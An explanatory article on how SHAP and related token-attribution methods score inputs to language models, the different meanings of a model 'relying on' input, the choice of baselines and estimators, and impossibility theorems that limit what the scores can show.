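# How reliably SHAP and other token attributions show what a language model relies on

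## What does it mean to say that a language model relies on part of its input?

Token attribution methods explain a language model's output for a given input. They assign each piece of the input an attribution score, a number for how much that piece influenced the output. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, takes its scoring rule from game theory. Engineers use the scores to trace errors and look for bias, and researchers add them up to say what kind of input a model relies on. But "relies on" has at least four meanings, and a score that is right under one can be wrong under another.

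### Tokens, predictions and scores

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. The software that splits text into tokens ignores grammar, so tokens in program code often do not match the units of the programming language. When a token could belong to two units, *TokenScope* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting code models, uses a fixed order of priority that puts names ahead of brackets and commas.

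The model works by predicting the next token. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far, one token is picked and added to the end, and the process repeats. Engineers make a bug fixer by training the model further on pairs of faulty and repaired code. The model then writes the repaired code token by token, with the faulty code and everything it has already written as context.

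Here is a short Java method with a bug, simplified from an example in Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*:

```java
/** Empties the queue and notifies nearby devices. */
private void emptyQueue() {
    for (Item item : queue) {
        adapter.addItem(item);
    }
    queue.clear();
}
```

The method empties the queue but never notifies anything. The fix is to add `adapter.notifyDataSetChanged();` at the end. The requirement to notify the devices appears only in the comment, and Vitale and colleagues argue that neither a person nor a model could find the bug without it. That is probably too strong. Android code usually makes this call after changing an adapter's contents, so a model trained on enough Android code might add it from the pattern alone. Attribution should settle questions like whether a particular model used the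 comment or the pattern.

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, gives the simplest procedure. We run the model on the full input and record the probability *p* of an output token. We then remove or mask input token *i*, run the model again and record the new probability *p_i*. The score of token *i* is *p* − *p_i*. If removing the word "devices" from the comment lowers the probability of `notify` from 0.70 to 0.45, "devices" scores 0.25. SHAP requires much more computation because it averages over many inputs with different tokens missing.

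Each score belongs to one input token and one output token, so an input of 60 tokens and a repair of 70 yield 4,200 scores. Researchers have to combine these scores before they can draw any conclusion about the comment as a whole.

All of this is post-hoc explanation: it happens after training and leaves the model as it was. In their survey, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, contrast explanation by such secondary methods with attempts to understand a model's inner workings. The attraction is that the model's makers need not have planned for it. That is also the weakness, according to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Ordinary training rewards good predictions and nothing else, so there is no reason why a model's response to a text with holes in it should mean anything. (They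 work for Guide Labs, which builds models with attribution trained in, so they have a stake in the argument.)

### Four meanings of "relies on"

In the plainest sense, a language model relies on part of its input if removing that part changes the output. To test this, an experimenter can delete the comment, run the same trained model again, and see whether the missing line still appears. This is an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace part of the input or the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. We call that change the removal effect. Researchers also ablate components inside a model.

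Much of the literature on code models uses "rely on" in this way. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tests how far models rely on names when they recognise algorithms. Replacing the real names with random ones lowered recall (the share of true cases that a model finds) by 4 to 5 percentage points. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found larger drops when models predicted a program's output, a task where names should not matter. Obscuring the names lowered the first-attempt success rate from 85.7% to 76.1% on one benchmark and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another.

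For a whole data set, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn the idea into a ratio that they call model reliance:

model reliance = average error with the part scrambled ÷ average error with the input intact

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the part doubles the error. Scrambling a part means replacing it with the corresponding part of another, unrelated example. For the Java method, that would mean attaching some other method's comment, which can give a very different result from deleting the comment. *Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025) reports earlier work by Macke and Doyle on generating software tests, in which incorrect comments did substantial damage while missing ones did little. So even the simplest meaning of reliance depends on what replaces the original part.

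SHAP instead measures the average contribution of a part across many partial inputs. Suppose the programmer had named the method `emptyQueueAndNotifyDevices`, and the model writes the missing line with probability 0.8 when it has the comment, the name or both, and with probability 0.2 when it has neither. Deleting only the comment or only the name now leaves the probability at 0.8, because the other carries the same information. Adding the comment raises the probability by 0.6 when the name is absent and by 0 when it is present, so SHAP gives the comment the average, 0.3. By the same reasoning, the name also gets 0.3.

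The removal effect of zero correctly describes what would happen if someone stripped this comment, and the average contribution of 0.3 correctly reflects that the comment holds something the model can use. The error is to report 0.3 as the loss to expect from stripping comments. This kind of overlap is not unusual in code. Le and colleagues treat names and comments as a single channel that conveys a program's intent, alongside the structure that determines its behaviour.

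Statisticians often also take reliance to mean that a model does worse when *trained* without the part. To test this, they fit the model twice, with the part and without it, and compare the results. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for measuring the importance of input variables, describes versions of this test for single variables and for whole groups, with another round of training for each variable or group. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this retraining effect belongs to a different family from SHAP, which holds the fitted model fixed. Fisher and colleagues argue that because the comparison involves two models, it does not measure how much either of them relies on the part. They call it algorithm reliance instead.

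The Java method shows how the removal effect and the retraining effect can differ. A model trained on thousands of commented methods might repair this one only when the comment is present. A second model, trained on the same methods with every comment stripped, might learn instead that a loop of `addItem` calls usually ends in a notification, and repair just as many bugs. Comments would then have a large removal effect in the first model but a retraining effect of zero. This is possible because many models can fit the same data about equally well while depending on different inputs, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The retraining effect can also be the larger of the two. Training data rich in comments might teach a model things about code that it also applies to uncommented code, and deleting comments from a single prompt would not reveal that benefit.

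In the strictest sense, a language model relies on part of its input when some computation inside the model that leads to the output uses the information from that part. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish this from the weaker finding that the information is present. A small classifier may be able to read a property off a model's internal activity even though nothing later in the model uses it.

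Imani and colleagues tested whether three 32-billion-parameter models contain information about code comments and whether they use it. Classifiers could tell from the models' internal activity whether a piece of Java code contained comments, so the information was present. The researchers then pushed that activity towards or away from the pattern for "comment" and had the models complete, translate and revise code. Performance changed by between −90% and +67%, depending on the model and task. This is better evidence that the models use the information, although such a forceful edit may disturb computations unrelated to comments.

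A model can also use part of its input internally even when removing that part doesn't change the output. The bug fixer may take "notifies" from the comment but still write the same line without it, because the name or the `addItem` pattern is enough. Something similar happens among a model's components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual attention heads, the smaller units within a layer, though the repair is partial and noisy.

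Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that "repair" is the right word. In the four models they tested, some later components always oppose the signal, and deleting the signal only removes that opposition. Under either explanation, a small change after an ablation does not show that the model wasn't using the ablated part.

A large change in the output is also ambiguous. As Hu and colleagues stress, an intervention can show that a part of the input matters without showing what it does. Deleting the comment might worsen the model's output because the model was using the comment's meaning, or because it has rarely seen a method without a comment.

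### Why a convincing heatmap is not evidence

People usually see attribution scores as a heatmap, with high-scoring tokens in darker colours. The faithfulness of such an explanation is easy to confuse with its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person.

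A programmer judging a heatmap of the Java method compares it with how a programmer would find the bug. A heatmap with "notifies" and "devices" in dark red will therefore be convincing, since those words reveal the bug to a human reader. If the model produced the line from the `addItem` pattern, the heatmap is wrong but just as convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.

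Even if people work better with an explanation, it may not show what the model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

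*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard interpretability methods, including attribution, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about its task, so training cannot be the reason the explanation looks sensible.

A fairer test is to erase the tokens that the heatmap marks as important and check whether the output changes, then erase the unimportant ones and check whether it stays the same. Bau Lab's notes call ablation the ground truth for attribution. That seems right if "relies on" means that removing a token changes the output, but doubtful for the other meanings. Reading a heatmap this way also assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in the literature but do not endorse it. The assumption fails, for example, in code where a method's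 name repeats its comment.

Researchers have not agreed on a better test. A model's reasoning can't be observed directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the verdicts can vary across tasks and models. Madsen and colleagues propose two conditions that can be checked. The scores should predict the effect of intervening on the model, and the intervention should produce inputs like those the model was trained on. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, rather than simply whether it is faithful. An explanation also has to be faithful to something specific. For example, a score of 0.3 for the comment can match its average contribution exactly but poorly predict the effect of removing it.

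### From tokens to categories

Researchers who study code models are often more interested in kinds of token than in single tokens. *Explainable AI for Pre-Trained Code Models* (2022) groups scores by seven types of token, such as method names, variables and keywords, to describe what the models have learned. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) averages a model's attention weights for each of 21 kinds of statement to simplify programs. Vitale and colleagues use SHAP to rank types of comment by their importance for bug fixing.

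A ranking of this kind raises two questions. Does a single token's score reliably show what the model relies on? If so, is the sum of the scores for all the tokens in a category also reliable?

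## How does SHAP turn a model's output into a score for each token?

A token's SHAP score is the average change in the model's output when that token is added to the input, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added. Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the tokens as the members and the model's output as the earnings. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on earlier attempts to apply the rule to trained models and named the family of methods SHAP.

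### The formula on two words

Suppose a model rates how positive a phrase is, and gives these ratings when all or part of "not bad" is present:

| Words present | Rating |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −0.1 |
| "bad" | −0.6 |
| "not bad" | +0.3 |

The words can join in two orders. If "not" comes first, it moves the rating from 0 to −0.1, and "bad" then moves it from −0.1 to +0.3. If "bad" comes first, it moves the rating from 0 to −0.6, and "not" then moves it up to +0.3. SHAP averages the two contributions of each word:

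"not": (−0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = +0.4

"bad": (+0.4 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = −0.1

Deleting "bad" from the full phrase lowers the rating from +0.3 to −0.1, so removal gives the word a score of +0.4. The SHAP score for "bad" has the opposite sign because half its weight goes to the effect of adding "bad" without "not" before it. Deleting only "bad" from the full phrase doesn't test that case.

For an input of *n* tokens, the score of token *i* is

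φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of tokens that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and v(S) is the output when only those tokens are present. The factorial factor is the share of all possible token orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before *i*. Each size of S, from no tokens to all the others, gets a total weight of 1/*n*. In a 200-token input, the comparison that removes only *i* from the full text therefore gets only 1/200 of the weight. Much of the remaining weight goes to comparisons between texts with many tokens missing.

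The case for this formula rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output for the full input minus the output for the empty one. For "not bad", 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.
- Symmetry: two tokens get equal scores if they make the same difference to every set that contains neither.
- Null player: a token that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if the value function is a sum of two others, each token's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

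Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies all four conditions. Lundberg and Lee argued for it from a different list. Their main condition is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a token contributes at least as much to every set, the token's score must not fall. They thought this made symmetry redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their method adds the inputs in one fixed order and credits each with its contribution when it is added. This satisfies Lundberg and Lee's conditions but not symmetry. When the output is the product of three inputs that all equal 1, the last input added gets all the credit.

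That error is easy to fix by restoring the symmetry axiom. A more serious problem is that the user wants to know about the model, but the axioms only constrain how the scores follow from *v*, not how *v* is built from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that researchers build *v* in many ways, and that each way gives unique Shapley values, which differ widely from one way to another.

### What stands in for a missing token

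The value function assigns a value to the model's output when only some tokens are present. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes methods of this kind by three choices: how they remove parts of the input, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each part's influence. Shapley's formula specifies only the third choice.

The output that SHAP explains could be a token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or its log odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The same contributions can rank differently on these scales. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 are equal in probability, but the first is about 18 times as large in log odds.

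A language model has no setting for "token absent", so the researcher has to choose a baseline to represent removal. Deleting the token means comparing the original with a shorter text, so "not bad" without "not" becomes "bad". Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) note in *llmSHAP* that even an empty prompt is a valid input that gets a reply. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the model's output for the full prompt and its output for the empty one, not the difference from zero.

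Replacing a removed token with a mask token keeps its place and marks that something is missing. This suits models like BERT, which were trained to fill in masked words, but many text generators have no mask token. For these, the SHAP library uses an ellipsis ("…"), and it can replace a whole run of missing tokens with one mask. But text generators are trained on ordinary writing, where an ellipsis suggests hesitation or a cut, so the "…" in "… bad" is not quite a neutral blank.

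The researcher can also fill the gap with another sampled token, or work directly on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model. Bau Lab lists embeddings of zeros, padding tokens (fillers that bring short texts up to a fixed length) and average embeddings among the options, and warns that the choice can change scores dramatically. An embedding of zeros is simple, but it may not have the same effect on the model as a missing token.

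Suppose the researcher in the "not bad" example replaces missing words instead of deleting them, using "very" for "not" and "good" for "bad". Suppose also that the model rates "very good" at +0.8, "not good" at −0.5 and "very bad" at −0.8, and still rates "not bad" at +0.3. The formula now gives "not" a score of −0.1 and "bad" a score of −0.4. The score of "not" has changed sign, although the model and the phrase are the same. The scores now explain why "not bad" gets a worse rating than "very good", whereas with deletion they explained why it gets a better rating than an empty text. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a heatmap does not show which one its maker chose.

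Sampled replacements can also change the model's output in their own right. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examined a version of BERT that classed the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure what "plot" contributes when "confusing" is missing, one sample compared "plot is fun but brief" with "practice is fun but brief". The model gave the negative class a probability of 0.03 with "plot" and 0.51 with "practice". That sample therefore counts "plot" as strong evidence *against* the negative class, though Lu's reference ranking places it second, after "confusing", among the words that support that class. Larger samples of replacements drawn at random from the data mostly failed to rank "plot" and "but" as the reference does. The reference ranking is also open to doubt, since it came from testing candidates proposed by researchers. But the odd result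 clearly arose because "practice" was not neutral. Lu recommends replacements that carry no information about the label.

### Marginal and conditional expectation

When researchers average over many replacements, they have to decide where to draw them from. Write *x* for the actual input, X for a random one and *f* for the model. The two standard value functions are

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

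marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional version replaces missing tokens with ones that usually accompany the tokens that are present, while the marginal version draws replacements from the data as a whole, regardless of which tokens are present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional expectation, but because it is hard to compute, they approximate it with the marginal one. The two are equal if the parts of the input are statistically independent. A further shortcut, which also assumes a linear model, replaces each missing part with its average.

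*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal expectation, used as an approximation in SHAP, is better than the conditional expectation in SHAP's definition. Its example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output is the value of the first. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the scores must add up to the difference, 0.5. Under the conditional expectation, knowing that either input is 1 means that both are, which raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Each input therefore gets 0.25, even though the second has no effect on the model's output. Under the marginal expectation, the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.

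The null-player axiom still holds here, but it applies to *v*, not to the model. A conditional *v* includes the correlations in the data, so the second input does affect *v*. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same in a linear model that predicts the course of diabetes, where all seven of the ten variables that the model did not use got non-zero conditional scores.

Suppose a bug-fixing model ignores comments and uses only method names. A comment about notifying devices makes it more likely that the missing method name also mentions notifying, so a conditional value function would credit the comment. That may be useful to someone studying what comments reveal about code, but it is a bad way to find out whether the model uses them. On this point, Janzing and colleagues seem right. They argue that putting a value into a program's input is a causal intervention, which leaves the distribution of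 the other inputs unchanged. Marginal sampling follows this reasoning, but it combines words that nobody would write together.

The conditional version is also hard to compute for text. The direct method averages the output over training examples that agree with the input on the tokens in S, but few texts share more than a few tokens in the same positions. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the input is unique in the data, all parts of the input get equal scores, whatever the model does. In practice, a second language model has to fill in the missing tokens, and the tokens it tends to choose then affect the scores.

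For text, the SHAP library by default replaces tokens with one fixed mask instead of averaging over possible replacements. Sundararajan and Najmi call this type of method Baseline Shapley and prove that it gives a score of zero to any input the model ignores. It therefore avoids the false credit of the conditional version, but its scores depend on how the mask affects the model's output.

### How software estimates the scores

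An input of 200 tokens has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, so nobody computes the formula exactly. The simplest way to estimate the scores is to mask every token and run the model, then restore the tokens one at a time in a random order, running the model after each step. Each change in the output is one sample of the restored token's contribution. Repeating this with new random orders and averaging each token's samples gives the estimated scores. Within a single order the changes add up exactly to the total, but the individual scores are very noisy. In "not bad", a single order gives "bad" either +0.4 or −0.6, and averaging about 100 orders reduces the standard error to 0.05.

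KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. The software draws random subsets of tokens, runs the model on each, and fits a formula that starts from a constant and adds one coefficient for every token present. The coefficients are the scores. The trick lies in how much weight each subset gets in the fit:

weight of S = (n − 1) ÷ [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

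C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full input, so the fit must match both exactly. The fit depends mostly on nearly full and nearly empty texts. With 200 tokens, for example, all the subsets that lack exactly one token have a combined weight of 1, while all those with exactly 100 tokens have a combined weight of 0.02.

Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights and all subsets included, the regression returns the Shapley values, even if the model isn't linear. For "not bad", the coefficients must add up to 0.3, and the pair that best fits the single-word ratings of −0.1 and −0.6 is the Shapley values, +0.4 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad". With fewer subsets, the regression gives an estimate, which is usually better than the one from direct sampling with the same number of model calls.

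For text, the SHAP library also offers the partition explainer, which reduces the number of subsets by arranging the tokens in a tree. It treats the two halves of the text as players, runs the model with neither half, each half alone, and both together, and divides the credit as in the "not bad" example. It then splits each half in two and measures the quarters, once with the other half present and once with it absent, continuing down to single tokens. The results are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players in nested groups.

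In a balanced tree for 200 tokens, each token has about eight splits above it, so SHAP scores it against roughly 2⁸ combinations of other tokens instead of 2¹⁹⁹. If the user sets a low limit on model calls, the splitting stops early and SHAP assigns scores to whole chunks of text, as its *Partition explainer* notebook explains. The tokens in a chunk share its score, so the score shown for a single word may be a share of its phrase's score.

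*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) also uses a tree, but takes it from the sentence's grammar. It tests a word only in combinations that follow the levels of the parse tree. This saves many calls to the model but loses the efficiency property, which means the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

### GradientExplainer

All the estimators so far only need the model's outputs. GradientExplainer also needs its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a number in the input changes slightly. It computes expected gradients, a method that Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced:

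φᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ

The software randomly draws a background text x′ from a set the user supplies and a number α between 0 and 1. It mixes the embeddings of the two texts, giving the input a weight of α and the background a weight of 1 − α. It then computes the gradient of the output at that mixture, multiplies it by the difference between the input and background embeddings, and averages the results over many draws. The SHAP library takes 200 draws by default. Captum, another library with a version of the method, takes 5, which is very few because each draw involves two random choices.

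In this formula, *i* refers to a single number in an embedding, not a token. If each embedding has 768 numbers, an input of 200 tokens gets 153,600 scores. Researchers add up each token's 768 scores to get a single score for it. This preserves the total, but large positive and negative scores within a token can cancel out.

The background must have the same shape as the input, so the software compares the fourteenth token with the fourteenth token of another text, or with padding if that text is shorter. A mixture halfway between the embeddings of "devices" and "queue" usually matches no token, so text never gives the model such an input.

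"Not bad" shows why this matters. Let *a* and *b* say how far the embeddings of "not" and "bad" have moved from an empty reference (0) to the actual word (1). Two models could behave as follows in between:

model 1: f = −0.1a − 0.6b + ab

model 2: f = −0.1a − 0.6b + ab²

Both models give exactly the four ratings in the table above, so no experiment that deletes words could distinguish them, and SHAP with deletion gives "bad" a score of −0.1 in both. The gradient formula with the empty reference gives "bad" −0.1 in model 1 but +0.07 in model 2, because the sign of its score depends on how the model treats inputs that no text can produce.

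Gradient scores approximate SHAP values only if, as Captum's documentation states, the input features are independent and the explanation adds up their separate effects. The model must also be close to linear between each background text and the input. Words in a sentence are not independent, and a language model is far from linear. GradientExplainer is still a usable attribution method, but the "SHAP values" that papers report from it are much looser approximations than the formula suggests. *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2023) reports such values for language models that write and repair code.

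### Scores for generated text

Software usually explains a longer output one token at a time. In an example from Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a model reads "Is this the Krusty Krab?" and starts its reply with "No,". The software first scores the eight input tokens for their effect on "No". It then appends "No" to the input, holds it fixed, and scores the same eight tokens for their effect on the comma. Liu and colleagues also score the earlier output tokens, because these influence the next token too.

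Because the software holds the earlier output fixed, a comment that decides a whole line can have high scores for just one token in it. In the Java example, the comment may strongly influence the model's choice of `notify`. But when the software scores the rest of `notifyDataSetChanged`, the fixed output already contains `adapter.notify`, so the rest is easy to predict with or without the comment.

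To get one score per input token, researchers combine the lists of scores for the different output tokens. Adding them up is justified if the scores explain log probabilities, because the log probability of a whole reply is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. By the linearity axiom, the summed scores are then the SHAP scores for the whole reply. SHAP's own code for generated text uses log odds, for which this doesn't hold. Some researchers normalise each list before combining, for instance so that its absolute values add up to 1, which gives a predictable semicolon as much weight as `notify`.

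Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so the alternative is to compare whole replies. TokenSHAP, a 2024 method that Naudot and colleagues describe and build on, samples combinations of prompt tokens and runs the model on each partial prompt. A separate model turns every answer into a vector, and the value of a combination is the cosine similarity between its answer and the answer to the full prompt. A token scores highly if leaving it out makes the answers less similar to the full prompt's answer.

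The meaning of the score now depends on how the second model measures similarity. This is a concern for a bug fixer because a general-purpose text model may rate two versions of a method as almost identical when they differ only in whether they include the `notifyDataSetChanged` call, although only one is correct.

Models usually sample their answers, so they can answer the same partial prompt differently each time. In the Shapley formula, the value of each combination is added in some places and subtracted in others, and efficiency depends on these terms cancelling out. Naudot and colleagues show that they may not cancel if the model generates a fresh answer each time. Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it restores efficiency and reduces the number of calls. But the scores then reflect only one draw of the model's answers, so the user may think the model is more predictable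 than it is.

### LIME, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out

Like KernelSHAP, LIME masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear formula to the outputs, but it weights the texts by a rule of thumb that favours those close to the original. It often adds a penalty that keeps the formula simple. Without the penalty, the score of "bad" in "not bad" could be anywhere from −0.1 (if all four inputs are weighted equally) to almost +0.4 (if the empty text gets hardly any weight). Lundberg and Lee object that such weights are arbitrary and that the scores need not add up to the output. But a user who cares about small edits to a real text might well prefer LIME's weights.

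Integrated Gradients uses the same gradient formula as GradientExplainer, but with one fixed reference in place of a random background, and it moves steadily along the line from the reference to the input. Its scores add up to the difference in output between the two. They are still not Shapley values in general. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the input (5, 1) and the reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the second number, since it alone limits the result. Shapley's formula gives each number 0.5, because the result stays at 0 until both are present. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5 for the Shapley scores, which its own definition does not yield.)

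Leave-one-out, the simple procedure from Bau Lab's notes, removes one token at a time from the full input. It gives "not" +0.9 and "bad" +0.4, a total of 1.3 for a phrase with a rating of 0.3. Naudot and colleagues prove that it keeps symmetry and the null-player property but not efficiency. However, unlike SHAP, it exactly predicts the effect of deleting a single token for the chosen baseline.

### The cost for 200 tokens

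| Method | Model runs for one output token | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | one run per subset |
| Leave-one-out | 201 | one run per token, plus the full input |
| Sampled orders | about 20,000 | 100 orders |
| KernelSHAP or LIME | at least about 200, usually far more | the user; an unpenalised fit needs at least as many runs as scores |
| Partition explainer | about 40,000 | the square of the number of tokens, unless the user stops it earlier |
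| GradientExplainer | 200, each with a gradient | the library's default |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300, each with a gradient | the usual recommendation, according to Erion and colleagues |

Longer outputs raise these figures more for some methods than for others. When the software holds the reply fixed, one run gives the probabilities of all its tokens, so a method that only masks tokens can explain a 70-token reply with as many runs as it needs for a single token. Gradients need a separate computation for each output token, so GradientExplainer's 200 computations become 14,000 for the same reply. Comparing whole replies is slower still, because the model has to write a new reply for every partial prompt.

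Naudot and colleagues reduce the number of model calls by computing Shapley values within a small window that slides along the prompt, leaving the tokens outside it in place. With a three-token window, a 200-token prompt needs about 1,600 calls, but the scores lose two Shapley properties, efficiency and symmetry. For long documents, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2024) report in *TextGenSHAP* that shortcuts specific to language models cut the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes.

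## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

A SHAP score averages a token's effect over many partial inputs, but users usually want to know something narrower, such as whether deleting or altering the token would change the output. Several mathematical results limit how well the score can answer such questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the most general one. If the model could be any member of a flexible class, such as neural networks, a user who sees only the scores has no guarantee of predicting how the output responds to small changes in the input any better than by guessing.

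### Reliance as a hypothesis test

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete, or efficient, if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear, in the sense used here, if it meets a condition on models that are sums of separate functions, one for each input: each input must get the score it would get from its own function alone.

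SHAP with the marginal expectation has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues define Integrated Gradients with a random reference, so the theorem also covers GradientExplainer. The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out or LIME, because they are not complete.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output stays the same when one input moves slightly (the null hypothesis) or rises (the alternative). The user applies some rule to the scores, for example "reject the null hypothesis if the score is above 0.1". Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

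specificity = the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis, over all models for which it is true

sensitivity = the lowest probability of rejecting it, over all models for which the alternative is true

For any complete and linear method and any rule, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Always rejecting the null hypothesis achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both rules reach the limit without using the attribution scores, so no rule that uses the scores can beat them in the worst case.

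Researchers do draw such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

### Different behaviour, same score

The proof constructs two models that respond differently near the input but receive the same score. A model with a single input is enough to show how. Completeness then fixes the score as the output minus the average output. Let the input be 0, let the baseline be spread evenly from −1 to 1, and define

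bend(x) = −6.25 × max(0, x − 0.2)

| Model | Output near 0 | Average output | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0 | flat | 0 | 0 |
| f(x) = x | rising | 0 | 0 |
| f(x) = bend(x) | flat | −1 | 1 |
| f(x) = x + bend(x) | rising | −1 | 1 |

The bend has no effect below 0.2, but it lowers the average output by 1, which raises the score by 1. The score therefore shows whether the model has the bend, which the user did not ask about, but not whether the output rises near 0. A single unit of a neural network can add the bend, and changing the bend's steepness can produce any other score. For models with many inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues add up one such function per input, and linearity lets them set each score separately.

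The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about and that inputs vary continuously, as embeddings do but tokens don't. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but they don't write it out.

The same trick shows that a word's SHAP score doesn't determine the effect of deleting it. In the "not bad" example, "bad" had a SHAP score of −0.1, and deleting it lowered the rating by 0.4. Now take a second model that rates "not" at +0.3, "bad" at −0.2 and "not bad" at +0.3. The SHAP scores are again +0.4 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad", but deleting "bad" changes nothing. In a two-word phrase, any SHAP score for "bad" is compatible with any removal effect (the drop in rating when "bad" is deleted), as long as the model can rate "bad" alone at twice the score, minus the removal effect.

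### Groups of inputs

In an appendix, Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of inputs. For any group, and any two ways the output might respond when the group's members change, there is one model that responds in the first way and another that responds in the second, yet every member scores zero in both. The group's total is then also zero in both models, so adding up scores by category does not get around the theorem.

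In this proof, the members of the group affect the output separately, so the failure doesn't depend on interactions. Interactions can cause further errors in category totals. The result also applies to the sum that GradientExplainer users take over the numbers in a token's embedding.

### Is the worst case rare?

Because a worst-case theorem could depend on models that nobody would train, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution and an input of 1. They report that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope, which determines whether a small increase in the input raises the output, at least a quarter of the time. Their proof gives a minimum of about 29%.

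For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The score is then 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. If a = 1, the score is −0.64, yet increasing the input raises the output. The signs disagree whenever *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens in 31% of draws. (The proof also needs the baseline to average zero, a condition missing from the paper's statement of the result. If the baseline is always 0.8, the signs disagree in only about 2% of draws.)

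They then tested trained networks on five tabular data sets, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and on three image data sets of handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. For each data set they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test examples. To measure how a network responded to an input, they moved that input by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 of these altered versions. They used the outputs to determine whether raising the input gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input. Finally, they checked how well the scores predicted these two results, using 40 different thresholds.

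SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

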